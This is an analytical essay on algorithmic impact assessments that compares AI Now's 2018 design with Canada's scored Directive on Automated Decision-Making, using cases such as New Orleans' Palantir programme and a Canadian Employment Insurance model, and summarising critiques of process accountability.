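# Algorithmic impact assessments as process accountability, and the critiques of them

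## What an algorithmic impact assessment is, and how AI Now designed it

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a documented review of the likely effects of an automated decision system on people and communities. An organisation usually carries it out before using the system. An automated decision system is technology that assists or replaces a human decision-maker's judgment. Examples include software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, statistical models that rate teachers, and algorithms that assign children to schools. In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of AI, published a detailed design for AIAs in public agencies. Canada's federal government made its own version compulsory for most departments from 2019.

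By 2018 American courts, police forces and school districts were already using algorithmic systems, and people outside them often didn't know which ones. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues pointed out in AI Now's proposal, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), that few agencies had to disclose them. The public depended on what journalists, researchers and records requests happened to uncover. Officials could be just as poorly informed. When a media law class at the University of Maryland filed requests in all fifty states about criminal risk assessment algorithms, the students sometimes had to explain to the officials handling the requests what a criminal justice algorithm was. Without knowing where a system is used, people will find it hard to debate whether it discriminates or whether courts should use it.

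### Accountability for process and for results

Process accountability means having to justify how one reached a decision, while outcome accountability means having to answer for its results. A school uses the first when it judges teachers by their lesson plans and the second when it judges them by their pupils' test scores. Most real arrangements mix the two, according to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014), a review of research on how managers hold employees to account.

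Supporters of judging process argue that people control their procedures but often do not control the results, so judging results rewards the lucky. Laboratory experiments lend this some support. Participants who expected to explain their reasoning searched for information more thoroughly, made better-calibrated probability estimates and were less inclined to keep putting money into a failing project. Critics reply that procedures turn into "bureaucratic rituals", and that an employee can fake effort more easily than results, which Patil and colleagues call the "cosmetic compliance" critique. They also fault the experiments because participants mostly did not know which procedures their evaluators favoured, and so had to think hard about what they could defend. Staff in a real organisation usually do know, and may simply follow the approved procedure. This caveat applies to AIAs because AI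 Now wanted agencies to standardise their assessments so that outsiders could compare them.

An AIA mainly provides process accountability. The agency has to show what it considered and whom it consulted, but AI Now set no maximum error rate and no limit on how unequally a system may treat different groups. The design partly addresses outcomes too, because outside researchers examine the system once it is running and affected people can contest harmful uses that the agency has failed to correct.

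### The environmental model

AI Now borrowed the idea of an impact assessment from American environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before it takes an action that could significantly affect the environment, such as approving a railway. The agency does not have to pick the least damaging option, and NEPA itself does not stop it from going ahead once it has examined the damage carefully. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley* (1989) that the act prohibits "uninformed" rather than "unwise" agency action.

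Reisman and colleagues concede that environmental impact statements have "by no means solved" environmental degradation, but credit them with informing the public and making federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) describes a plausible mechanism for the second effect, in which an agency that must write about fish ends up with scientists on its staff who value fish and who then have a say in its internal decisions. One scholar found something like this at the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service.

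AI Now relied on Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* for its claim that environmental review had succeeded. But the article studied privacy impact assessments, which Congress had required of federal agencies since 2002 and which had fared worse. By the agencies' own figures, 16 per cent of the systems that needed an assessment had no complete or current one. The State Department's assessment for passports with radio chips was a page and a half long and did not discuss the risks. The Department of Homeland Security wrote 48 pages on the same basic technology for a border programme, which it later abandoned. Both departments worked under the same statute, so the legal requirement cannot explain the difference. Bamberger and Mulligan point to staff, expertise, internal structure and culture.

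The environmental model has also weakened since 2018. In May 2025, in *Seven County*, the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on what an impact statement covers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) explains. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finalized the repeal of the government-wide rules for carrying out the act.

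The data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, was more similar to the AIA. It covers companies as well as public bodies. AI Now objected that it had no built-in review by outside researchers, gave individuals no due-process route and was not made public. The last objection is not quite right, because organisations could choose to publish. According to A&L Goodbody's *WP29 publishes draft guidelines on DPIAs*, a law firm's summary of draft guidance from European regulators, the regulators encouraged publication but the law did not require it. An organisation must normally consult its regulator only if it cannot reduce a high risk. A European assessment may therefore have no outside reader, whereas AI Now designed the AIA for outside readers.

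### The steps in order

The agency begins the assessment before it signs anything, while it can still negotiate terms with a vendor and residents and elected officials can still object before the system affects anyone. The duty applies however the agency acquires the system, because ordinary purchasing rules miss many acquisitions. Seattle's police acquired a surveillance drone through a federal grant, and police in New York and Los Angeles bought surveillance tools with money from private foundations.

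This review produces four disclosures. The first is the agency's own definition of "automated decision system". Nobody wants an assessment of the spell-checker an official runs on meeting notes, but a definition narrow enough to exclude every trivial tool may also exclude the software that allocates school places or housing. AI Now offered sample wording instead of a rule. An education agency, for example, might cover tools "used to measure or evaluate" a teacher's effectiveness. The GDPR's definition of profiling would help some agencies, but it concerns individuals and would miss police software that forecasts crime by location. AI Now also wanted "system" to include the people around the software, since a judge can misread a sound risk score. Even an agency that believes it has no such systems must publish a definition, so that outsiders can see whether it leaves too much out. The agency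 still decides what its own review will cover, and only the later public stages can correct a definition that is too narrow.

Next the agency lists its existing and proposed systems, with the purpose, reach and timetable of each and any policies on internal use. The list is meant to end secrecy, and vendors may resist it by claiming trade secrets. Reisman and colleagues accept that a product may contain real secrets, but think these are unlikely to include the system's existence, its purpose or the results of the agency's own assessment. They want agencies to write contracts in which vendors waive secrecy over information needed for accountability, such as tests of accuracy and of unequal effects on different groups. They expected competition for government business to persuade vendors to agree, which seems optimistic where one supplier dominates. Seattle, which already had a disclosure law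 for surveillance technology, had begun publishing a list by March 2018 but had not started the full reports on tools it already used.

The agency then assesses each system itself for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, sets out what it will do about them, and explains why the system will on balance benefit the people it affects. AI Now asked for a version detailed enough for experts to scrutinise and a summary in plain language. The assessment should stop agencies from buying software that their own staff do not understand. It can still fail if the assessors do not know the communities affected. In Corpus Christi, Texas, assessors studying the environmental impact of a highway did not foresee that the route would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood, whose residents later reached a multi-million-dollar settlement. Assessors also decide how to define and measure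 impacts, so they may leave out harm that people suffer. AI Now therefore wanted agencies to talk to affected communities before the formal comment period opened.

The remaining disclosure is a plan for letting outside researchers examine the system soon after deployment, for instance within six months. Residents cannot be expected to audit software themselves, and some faults appear only across many decisions. An explanation of a single police stop in New York would not have revealed that Black and Latino men made up over 80 per cent of the people stopped. Researchers would often need training data or records of past decisions, but for many systems they would not need the source code. The agency would keep a public log of who had access and why.

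The weak point is how to pay for review. Reisman and colleagues feared that outside review would become "an unfunded tax" on researchers and communities, while in-house auditors might come to serve the agency's interests. They suggested either an independent office like an inspector general or a fund to pay outside auditors, and left the choice to each government.

Members of the public then comment on the disclosures, either all together or one at a time, raising objections and providing evidence that the agency's staff may have missed. AI Now saw some advantage in taking comments on the definition and the list first, since people who know what exists can ask better questions about the rest. After the comment period, there is a challenge period in which people can take a defective assessment to an oversight body or a court. The agency must also renew the assessment on a schedule, for example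 every two years, with new comment and challenge periods, so that it keeps up with changes to the system. If nothing significant has changed, a brief update is enough.

### The New Orleans case

AI Now's example is a predictive policing programme in New Orleans. Type Investigations (2018), in partnership with The Verge, reported that Mayor Mitch Landrieu signed an agreement in February 2012 to use software from the data-mining company Palantir for free. Police analysts used it to trace connections between people through gang records, jailhouse phone calls, social media and the cards on which officers noted their encounters with residents, even when they made no arrest. The city drew up a list of roughly 3,900 people at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence, as shooters or as victims. The agreement never went through public procurement because the software was a gift, and key council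 members learned of it from reporters six years later.

AI Now's rule on donated systems would have required a review before the mayor signed. It is less certain that the department's definition of an automated decision system would have covered the software. In 2016 a Palantir engineer advised the department against numerical risk scores and praised its practice of keeping human analysts involved. If the department had defined automated decision systems as software that scores people, it could have left this one out. If the system had been on the public list, council members and defence lawyers would have known of it from the beginning.

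A serious self-assessment would have had to address the encounter cards. Officers filled out more than 70,000 in 2011 and 2012, under a police chief who used the cards to measure their performance. Researcher access would have helped settle whether the programme worked. Two University of Cincinnati professors evaluated the city's violence-reduction strategy without knowing that it included Palantir's software, and found no statistically significant fall in homicides in the targeted neighbourhoods that matched the strategy's start date. On a two-year cycle, renewals would have come due in 2014 and 2016. The city instead extended the agreement three times out of public view.

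Reisman and colleagues conjecture that, with all this information, New Orleans would have reviewed the system more rigorously and "possibly" rejected it outright. Their best evidence is that, about two weeks after the story appeared, the mayor's office announced it would not renew the agreement (Type Investigations, *New Orleans ends its Palantir predictive policing program*, 2018). But the mayor was about to leave office, and the latest extension had been due to run out days before the story. The council's president said he was not necessarily against using data to help people at risk. The council also had no power to approve or reject police contracts, so an AIA alone would have informed its members without giving them a vote.

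Public deliberation later changed policy in New Orleans twice, in opposite directions. In December 2020 the city council banned predictive policing and facial recognition. The ordinance's original draft had also included approval procedures, oversight protocols and regular reporting, the parts that most resembled an AIA, but The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020) notes that the final version left them all out. In July 2022, with killings at levels last seen in the mid-2000s, the council voted to let police use facial recognition to investigate violent crimes, Insurance Journal (2022) reported.

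### The checkbox warning

Reisman and colleagues at AI Now warned that without oversight, an AIA could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget", and compared this danger to a common complaint about workplace training on sexual harassment. This is usually called box-ticking, which means completing the required documents without changing what anyone builds or decides.

A resident would have the right to challenge an agency for leaving a system off its list, letting a vendor's sweeping secrecy claim block researchers, or missing a key concern in its self-assessment. If the agency refused to fix the problem after the comment period, the resident could go to an oversight body or a court. Either would act as a forum, meaning a body that can question the agency, judge its answer and impose consequences.

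How much this protects people depends on what the forum may decide. According to Hite (2025), in *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, courts typically cancel an agency's action if it skipped the environmental review. But nothing in that act stops the agency from completing the review and approving the same project again. AI Now went further and wanted the public to be able to prevent the use of a system that "fails to benefit affected communities", which is a judgment about results. It cited as precedent a 2016 law in Santa Clara County, California, that requires elected supervisors to approve new surveillance technology before anyone uses it. The proposal did not specify how strictly a court should review an agency's self-assessment. A judge who showed the deference that *Seven County* now requires in environmental cases would probably find few self-assessments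 deficient.

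## How Canada's questionnaire sets a risk level and the duties that follow

Canada's federal government turned the impact assessment into a scored questionnaire. A department answers questions about its system, and the total score determines one of four impact levels, from I (little impact) to IV (very high impact). The level determines how much outside review, explanation and human involvement the system needs. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets administrative rules for federal departments, made the procedure compulsory through its Directive on Automated Decision-Making (the Directive), which took effect in April 2019 and gave departments a year to comply. AI Now's proposal had no such levels, so every system would have gone through the same steps, whatever its risk.

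### Who has to comply, and for which decisions

About 97 federal institutions must comply with the Directive, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Canada Revenue Agency is excluded because of its founding statute. The Directive also doesn't cover the Canadian Armed Forces, although it does cover the Department of National Defence. The 2023 version of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also leaves out the Auditor General, the Privacy Commissioner and other officers who report to Parliament. Provinces, cities and private companies have no duties under it.

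The Directive covers systems that make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. These include decisions on permits, benefits, entry to Canada, public service jobs and the approval of medicines. A system is covered even if it doesn't use AI, or if it only supplies a score, a summary or a recommendation to an official who makes the final decision. Under this rule, the Palantir software in New Orleans would not have been exempt from review merely because human analysts interpreted its output.

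Software is in scope if it replaces or assists judgment. That includes a program that sorts applications by complexity using machine-derived criteria, and a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action. It excludes a program that sorts applications by age and province under rules fixed in law, a chatbot that points clients to government websites, and software used for research, programme evaluation or policy drafting. A model that ranks individual benefit claims therefore needs an assessment, while one that helps officials redesign the benefit for everyone does not, though the Secretariat suggests that departments comply voluntarily in such cases.

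Tests on sample data are exempt, but a pilot is covered once its outputs affect real clients. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them, for instance by applying them to a new group of people. The Directive also excludes national security systems, but the Secretariat asks departments that use them for administrative decisions to follow every requirement they can without endangering security, and notes that some could still publish an assessment. A department that cannot meet a requirement may ask a government-wide technology review board for an exception. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* tells departments to check whether the Directive applies to AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own.

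### What the reviews changed

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) provided for a review every six months. The third review, whose changes took effect in April 2023, lengthened the interval to two years. It also extended the Directive to internal services such as hiring, performance management and security screening, according to the Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023). This gave federal employees protections that had previously covered only outside clients. Departments now had to publish both the AIA and the findings of any expert review before launching a system, so people could learn of the risks before it affected them. The review also strengthened the rules on bias testing and added questions about the reasons for automation and the effects on people with disabilities.

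A fourth review followed. Consultation ran until January 2025, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* gave late spring 2025 as the planned publication date. The Secretariat's draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would require departments to record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where staff overrule the system, and to use those records to correct problems. It would add human rights to what departments must test and monitor. A senior official would also have to approve a summary of how the system is fair, effective and transparent, and send it to the Secretariat before launch. However, the draft would drop the duty to release government-owned source code.

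The Secretariat's current guidance reflects some of these proposals. Departments must now approve their AIAs as well as review and update them, and the guidance has a second reporting requirement where the draft placed the summary for the Secretariat. The *Policy Summer Reading List* from IAB Canada, an advertising trade body, mentions human rights monitoring among the Directive's key elements. But the final text differs from the draft. For example, the clause on expert review has a different number in the current guidance than in either the 2023 text or the proposals.

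### From answers to a level

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The points for the risk answers add up to the raw impact score, which has a maximum of 169.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13.0% |
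| System | 9 | 17 | 10.1% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8.9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4.7% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30.8% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32.5% |

The impact questions cover effects on rights, dignity, health, income and the environment, as well as how long those effects last and whether they are reversible. The data questions cover matters such as personal information and security classification, and carry slightly more weight than the impact questions.

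The mitigation answers add up to a separate score of at most 77 points, 10 for consultation and 67 for measures such as audit trails, privacy safeguards and a way to contest decisions. If a department earns less than 80 per cent of these points, its final score (the "current score") equals its raw impact score. If it earns 80 per cent or more, its final score is the raw impact score minus 15 per cent. The deduction now begins at 62 points, up from 60 in October 2025, when the maximum was 75.

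The department then divides the current score by 169. Up to 25 per cent is Level I, 26 to 50 is Level II, 51 to 75 is Level III, and 76 or more is Level IV.

### The duties at each level

At every level, departments must test for bias before launch, monitor results afterwards, consult their lawyers, tell clients how to challenge a decision and publish information on how well the system works. Other duties increase with the level, and the table gives the main ones from the 2023 text. The numbers of reviewers in the table also match the current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

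| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice that a system is involved | Notice, plus published documentation about the system | As Level III |
| Explanation | Published explanation of common results | Individual explanation with any refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
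| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | People intervene at set points and make the final decision | As Level III |
| Training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head (the department's top official) | Treasury Board |

Under the 2023 text a department could also satisfy the peer review duty by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

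The duties increase most between Level II and Level III. Up to Level II, software may refuse someone a benefit without anyone looking at the case, but from Level III a person must make the decision, and the head of the department must have approved the system.

### A worked example

Suppose a department builds a system to decide benefit applications, and its answers to the risk questions total 90 points. That is 53.3 per cent of 169, which puts the system at Level III. With 61 mitigation points, the department has 79.2 per cent of the maximum and gets no deduction. With 62, it has 80.5 per cent, so its risk score falls from 90 to 76.5, or 45.3 per cent, and the system drops to Level II.

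With that one-point change, a person no longer has to make the final decision. The deputy head no longer has to approve the system, staff no longer have to take courses, and the department no longer has to publish the additional documentation. Under the peer review guide, the department is also no longer expected to have plans for keeping the service running if the system fails, as it would be at Levels III and IV. One expert must still review the system, and applicants still receive a notice and an explanation of any refusal.

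The deduction changes the level only for systems fairly near a boundary. It moves a raw impact score between 87 and 99 from Level III to Level II, and one between 129 and 149 from Level IV to Level III. A system with 110 points stays at Level III with or without the deduction. At 150 or above, no amount of mitigation clearly brings a system out of Level IV.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat states that carrying out the measures the Directive requires "does not alter the impact level" of a project. This is consistent with this arithmetic because a level changes only when a department completes a new AIA. Departments must complete the questionnaire twice, at the start of design and again before launch, and measures added in between can earn points the second time. A department that begins at Level III therefore has a reason to improve its safeguards, which is presumably the purpose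 of the deduction, but it also has a reason to look for the easiest remaining points. It can reach the threshold without consulting anyone, since the other measures offer 67 points and it needs only 62.

Even without the deduction, a single point can separate Level II from Level III. A raw impact score of 85 is 50.3 per cent, 86 is 50.9 and 87 is 51.5. The published ranges do not cover scores between 50 and 51 per cent, but one point changes the level however the software rounds them.

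A more basic problem is that the severity of a decision can do little on its own to raise the score. A system with the maximum 52 points for impact and the maximum 8 for the type of decision, but none elsewhere, would have 60 of 169 points, or 35.5 per cent, and land at Level II. The 2023 text describes Level IV decisions as often having "irreversible and perpetual" effects, yet a system with those effects could score as moderate. A system with full marks everywhere except impact and type of decision would have 109 points, or 64.5 per cent, and reach Level III.

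No real system would look quite like either of these. A system that makes life-changing decisions will usually handle personal information and attract public scrutiny, and it needs only 27 more points to reach Level III. Still, the level measures a project's overall risk, and people may mistake it for a measure of how badly the system could hurt someone. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* made that mistake more likely, because it distinguished the levels by how reversible and lasting a decision's effects were. The current page adds the system's context and the risk from its data, which better matches how the score is calculated.

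### A published assessment

Employment and Social Development Canada, the department that runs Employment Insurance, used the questionnaire for a system that handles recalculations of unemployment benefits when new information arrives about a claim. About 300,000 recalculations had come in each year since 2013, and over 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the cases where the model predicted no change and direct officers to the others.

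Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score was too low for a deduction, so the current score stayed at 30, which put the system at Level I. The department used an older version of the questionnaire, but 30 points would be 17.8 per cent on today's scale, which is also Level I. The system therefore needed no peer review, notice to claimants or special approval.

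Of the 30 points, 18 came from questions about data. The system uses personal information, draws on several sources and connects to other computer systems. The impact questions added 9 points, the project questions 2 and the type of decision 1. The department judged that the system would have little or no effect on claimants' rights, dignity, health or economic interests, and each of those answers added one point.

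The low level is defensible. The system looks only at terminated or dormant claims, officers check a random sample of those it marks as unchanged, and they recalculate any claim that a client asks about. But according to the assessment, the model could wrongly close the case of someone who is owed more money. The assessment states that the model "accurately identifies claims with no change in benefits at a rate of 90%". This could mean that the model misses a tenth of the unchanged claims, which would only give officers some unnecessary work. It could also mean that a tenth of the claims it closes should have changed, in which case some people may lose money and may not know to ask for a recalculation.

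Other answers are weaker. The department pasted the same two sentences about reducing the backlog into six different answers, including its explanations of why the system would hardly affect people's rights or their equality and dignity, though neither sentence mentions equality or dignity. The department also answered that the system would interface with other IT systems, which added 4 risk points. It later answered that the system used information in a closed system with no connection to any other system, and received a mitigation point. These two answers contradict each other under the form's definitions. Correcting the second would not have changed the level, but at Level I the Directive did not require any outside expert to look for such errors.

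### Self-assessment and unknown answers

The official responsible for the programme is also responsible for its assessment, and usually knows the most about the system and has the most to gain from a low risk level. Many answers require a prediction, such as whether an effect will be "moderate" or "high", and a department can choose the milder word without lying.

The rule on unknown answers makes this worse. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. On risk questions it has the opposite effect, because a department that has investigated and found a serious problem gets more points than one that never looked, and may face heavier duties as a result. Requiring the highest-scoring option for unknown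 risks would give departments a reason to investigate. It would also push many early projects into high levels before anyone had made the basic design choices, which may be why the Secretariat didn't adopt that rule. Departments should be able to replace guesses with facts when they complete the questionnaire the second time, but the instruction has no exception for that stage.

Peer review is the main check on these answers from Level II upwards. Under the guide, reviewers should begin by comparing the AIA with the available evidence. If they find discrepancies, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. Reviewers should have at least five years of relevant experience or, if the department agrees, a mix of education and experience, and they must disclose conflicts of interest. The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. It may reject their recommendations, but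 the guide asks it to give reasons and consider publishing them. Because the score determines whether peer review happens, a department that wrongly scores itself at Level I also avoids a review that might have caught the error.

### The case for scoring

The strongest reason to accept these flaws is that, without a crude score, departments may not treat systems consistently at all. A government with thousands of decisions to automate cannot examine every tool as closely as one that could do serious harm, and a department that faced the full set of duties for a minor sorting program might try to argue that the program was out of scope. Fixed levels let departments do less work on lower-risk systems. They also limit departments' discretion, because officials who have reported a serious risk cannot then decide that it needs no safeguards.

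The heavy weight on data is also defensible, because someone can check before launch whether a system uses personal information. At that stage, assessors can only predict the system's effect on dignity, and a score that relied mainly on predictions would be easier to manipulate.

The Secretariat also publishes the questions, their weights and the formula, and lets anyone reuse the tool. Departments must publish their final results in English and French. An outsider can therefore add up the points in the Employment Insurance assessment and spot the repeated answers and the contradiction about connections to other systems, which would be much harder if the risk rating were confidential. Departments must also update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change, so they can correct early mistakes. They choose the schedule, though the Secretariat suggests more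 frequent reviews for systems at Levels III and IV or those that affect many people.

### Oversight and sanctions

The Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees compliance. It also maintains the questionnaire, helps departments interpret the questions and guides them through publication. This work gives the office expertise, but the office may then have to judge an assessment it helped write. Only Level IV systems need formal approval from outside the department, and the Treasury Board must approve them before they can operate.

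The 2023 text allowed the Treasury Board to respond to non-compliance by taking any measure that it considered appropriate and that the Financial Administration Act permitted. The text referred to a separate framework that covered possible consequences for institutions and individuals, but set no fixed penalty for skipping an assessment or publishing a false one. The November 2024 draft left out the section on consequences. That deletion alone would not remove the board's powers, which come from the act.

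Mabkhout, in *Directive*, a French-language legal analysis that uses the Canadian text as its example, argues that directives of this kind lack a truly binding legal status. They are instructions within government, and the Treasury Board can insist that departments follow them. A department must tell a person who loses a benefit how to challenge the decision, but the 2023 text has no procedure for challenging the score that determined whether a human had to make that decision.

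## Who judges the assessment, and who decides what counts as an impact

*Assembling Accountability* (2021) offers a way to find gaps such as Canada's lack of a procedure for challenging a score. Moss, Watkins and colleagues wrote it for Data & Society, an American research institute, after comparing five older kinds of assessment: environmental reviews, American federal agencies' privacy assessments, the GDPR's data protection assessments, fiscal assessments and human rights assessments. Fiscal assessments estimate what a building project will cost a city and what it will bring in. Human rights assessments examine how a company's operations affect people's rights.

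### Who answers to whom

Moss and colleagues take their definition of accountability from a 2007 article by Mark Bovens, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can judge it. A company that sincerely audits its own software still does not meet this definition, because its auditors work for the people they question.

Environmental review comes closest to separating the company that pays for an assessment from the body that judges it. In 2014 Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. It hired consultants, who recorded the state of the soil, water and wildlife and compared the plan with a smaller one and with no drilling. The Bureau of Land Management then opened their report to public comment and weighed energy production against conservation before it issued the permit.

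The other regimes separate the two roles less clearly or give the forum less to judge by. City officials who approve a development after a fiscal assessment answer mainly to voters at the next election. A European data protection authority can fine a company, but it may see the assessment only if it asks. American agencies judge their own privacy assessments, and a company that commissions a human rights assessment decides which findings to act on. Moss and colleagues found that many proposals for AIAs also made the actor its own forum.

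More testing does not remove the need for a forum. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to help staff screen calls about child welfare. The algorithm has been through internal audits, an outside fairness audit, an ethics review and a critical study by the writer Virginia Eubanks. Their results often conflicted, partly because their methods were hard to compare. A forum with authority still has to decide which evidence counts and what the county must do about it.

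### Ten components and how they fail

Moss and colleagues identified ten components that all five regimes share and described how each can go wrong. An assessment needs a source of legitimacy, usually a law and an institution that enforces it. If the law is vague, companies go on regulating themselves, and if nobody pays for the work, it may never happen. The regime also has to define its actors and forum. An outside forum can still fail if it has no power to order changes, or if it lets the actor decide what counts as an adequate assessment.

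The catalyzing event is whatever triggers the assessment, such as an application for federal money. Broad exemptions encourage organisations to arrange their work so that it never triggers an assessment. The time frame determines when assessors work and whether they repeat the assessment. If they start too early, they don't know what the system will look like, and if they start after launch, it may already have caused harm. Timing also affects what evidence they can use, as *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* points out. Before launch they depend on tests, design records and earlier uses, while afterwards they can investigate what the system caused.

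Public access fails when an agency keeps too much secret or publishes a document so long and technical that only specialists can follow it. Public consultation becomes a formality when nobody has to act on the comments. Commenting is also unpaid work, and the people most exposed to a system may be least able to spare the time.

The choice of method limits what an assessment can find. Moss and colleagues criticise checklists and closed questionnaires for developers because they do not address a system's effects in the world, and much of Canada's form fits that description. Assessors may lack expertise or access to trade secrets, and consultants who want more work from an industry have a reason to judge it leniently. Assessors must compare very different effects on a common scale, and some harms will not fit it. They must also imagine a world without the system, which is harder to picture than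 the benefits a developer promises. A regime also needs to address harms and provide redress, including a way for people to report harms that the assessors missed and would otherwise probably miss again.

### How a complete assessment can miss the harm

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) that people construct impacts by choosing what to measure, rather than observing them directly. The measurements stand in for harms. In a hiring system, a difference in error rates between men and women is an impact, while the harm is that someone unfairly misses out on a job.

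Environmental assessors face the same gap. They estimate how much of a pollutant will enter the water, but the harm to people nearby is illness or lost crops. To connect the two, a chemist has to trace the toxin through groundwater, a clinician has to know what it does to the body, and a psychologist may have to study how exposed children learn. Environmental science has had decades to establish such links, much longer than algorithmic assessment has had.

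The choice of measure also depends on who is asking. In 2016 the city council of Menlo Park, California, wanted to know whether the city could afford a new development, so its consultants translated effects on schools, street safety and jobs into effects on the city's budget. That made sense for a council worried about money, but parents might have preferred to know about class sizes. Metcalf and colleagues call this "co-construction", because actors and forums settle what counts as an impact while they settle who is responsible for it.

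An assessment of Facebook in Myanmar shows how these assessments can go wrong. By 2018, more than half a million Rohingya refugees had fled violence in Myanmar for Bangladesh, and Facebook was under growing international pressure over its role. The company hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consulting group, to assess its effects on human rights. BSR's staff reviewed documents, visited Myanmar, and interviewed Facebook employees and about 60 people who might have been affected or had some other stake.

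BSR then sorted its findings under rights such as security, privacy, freedom of expression and an adequate standard of living. Under security, for example, it listed the risk that Facebook would fail to remove accounts that incited violence. It recommended that Facebook adopt a human rights policy and assess other high-risk markets. Facebook published the report, although no law required it to.

The procedure was fairly thorough, with outside assessors, fieldwork and a recognised international standard. Yet Moss and colleagues found that the report did not contain the word "refugee" or any synonym, and did not directly acknowledge the genocide. Looking for missing words is a rough test, and the entry on incitement shows that BSR had not ignored the violence. But BSR's general term, "rights holders", covers both a user whose post Facebook wrongly deleted and a family living in a refugee camp,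 which obscures how different their losses were. No forum could order Facebook to compensate the refugees, and the company could choose which recommendations to follow.

### AI Now's proposal and Canada's regime compared

The table applies the ten components to AI Now's 2018 proposal and to Canada's Directive with its questionnaire.

| Component | AI Now's proposal | Canada's regime |
|---|---|---|
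| Source of legitimacy | A law or rule that a government would have to adopt | A Treasury Board directive that binds about 97 federal institutions |
| Actors and forum | The agency answers to the public, then to an oversight body or court | The department answers to the Treasury Board and its Secretariat |
| Catalyzing event | A plan to acquire a system by any route, including as a gift | A plan to use a system that makes or supports an administrative decision |
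| Time frame | Before acquisition, with renewal on a schedule such as every two years | At the start of design and before launch, with updates on the department's own schedule |
| Public access | The definition, list of systems, self-assessment and plan for researchers | The final results and any peer review findings |
| Public consultation | A formal comment period | Up to 10 mitigation points for consultation, which a department can forgo |
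| Method | A written self-assessment, followed by outside research | A scored questionnaire |
| Assessors | Agency staff and outside researchers | Department staff, with expert reviewers from Level II upwards |
| Impact | Inaccuracy, bias and harm to communities, as the agency measures them | Effects on matters such as rights, health and income, within the form's fixed choices |
| Harms and redress | A right to challenge a defective assessment | A right to challenge a decision, but no procedure for challenging the score |

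Moss and colleagues concluded in 2021 that Canada's questionnaire cannot serve as a forum. That is true of the form itself, which doesn't allow follow-up questions. But Canada does have a forum in the Treasury Board, which is outside the department and can impose consequences, although only Level IV systems need its approval in advance. Moss and colleagues also observe that models like these mostly address government secrecy. People harmed by a biased system would still have to fight it through public pressure or lawsuits.

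A right to contest a decision differs from a right to contest an assessment. If Canada's Employment Insurance software wrongly closes someone's case, that person can ask for a recalculation and may get the money, but the model will keep treating similar claims the same way. Someone contesting the assessment would question whether the department was right to rate the system as low-risk, and a successful challenge could lead to expert review that benefits everyone. People would still need individual appeals even if the assessment were sound, because a good system still makes mistakes.

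Environmental law shows both the value and the limits of contesting assessments. Years of costly lawsuits have clarified what an adequate assessment must contain. Moss and colleagues say the Dakota Access oil pipeline was halted amid court findings that its assessment was inadequate, although according to the headline of one news story they cite, the operator was ignoring the court. They also warn that American courts have not reliably protected Black, Brown and Indigenous communities in environmental review.

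### Why organisations bend the duty

The people building a system usually know the most about it, so a law that requires them to assess it must leave them some discretion. Selbst argues in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that they will use that discretion to serve their organisation's existing priorities. Legal scholars call this "legal managerialism".

Selbst draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's account of how American companies responded to employment discrimination law. The law set broad goals, and managers had to work out what compliance meant. They came to treat discrimination as a litigation risk, or talked about diversity because they could show it helped the business. They set up offices, appointed diversity officers and ran training. Judges then accepted these structures as evidence of compliance, even where the workplace remained unequal. This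 process can leave a law with little effect even when no one intends to evade it.

Selbst limits the argument to private companies and says that public agencies need a separate analysis. But a similar pressure exists in government, where agencies tend to interpret new duties in terms of their main mission. For an agency whose job is to issue passports, privacy is a secondary concern.

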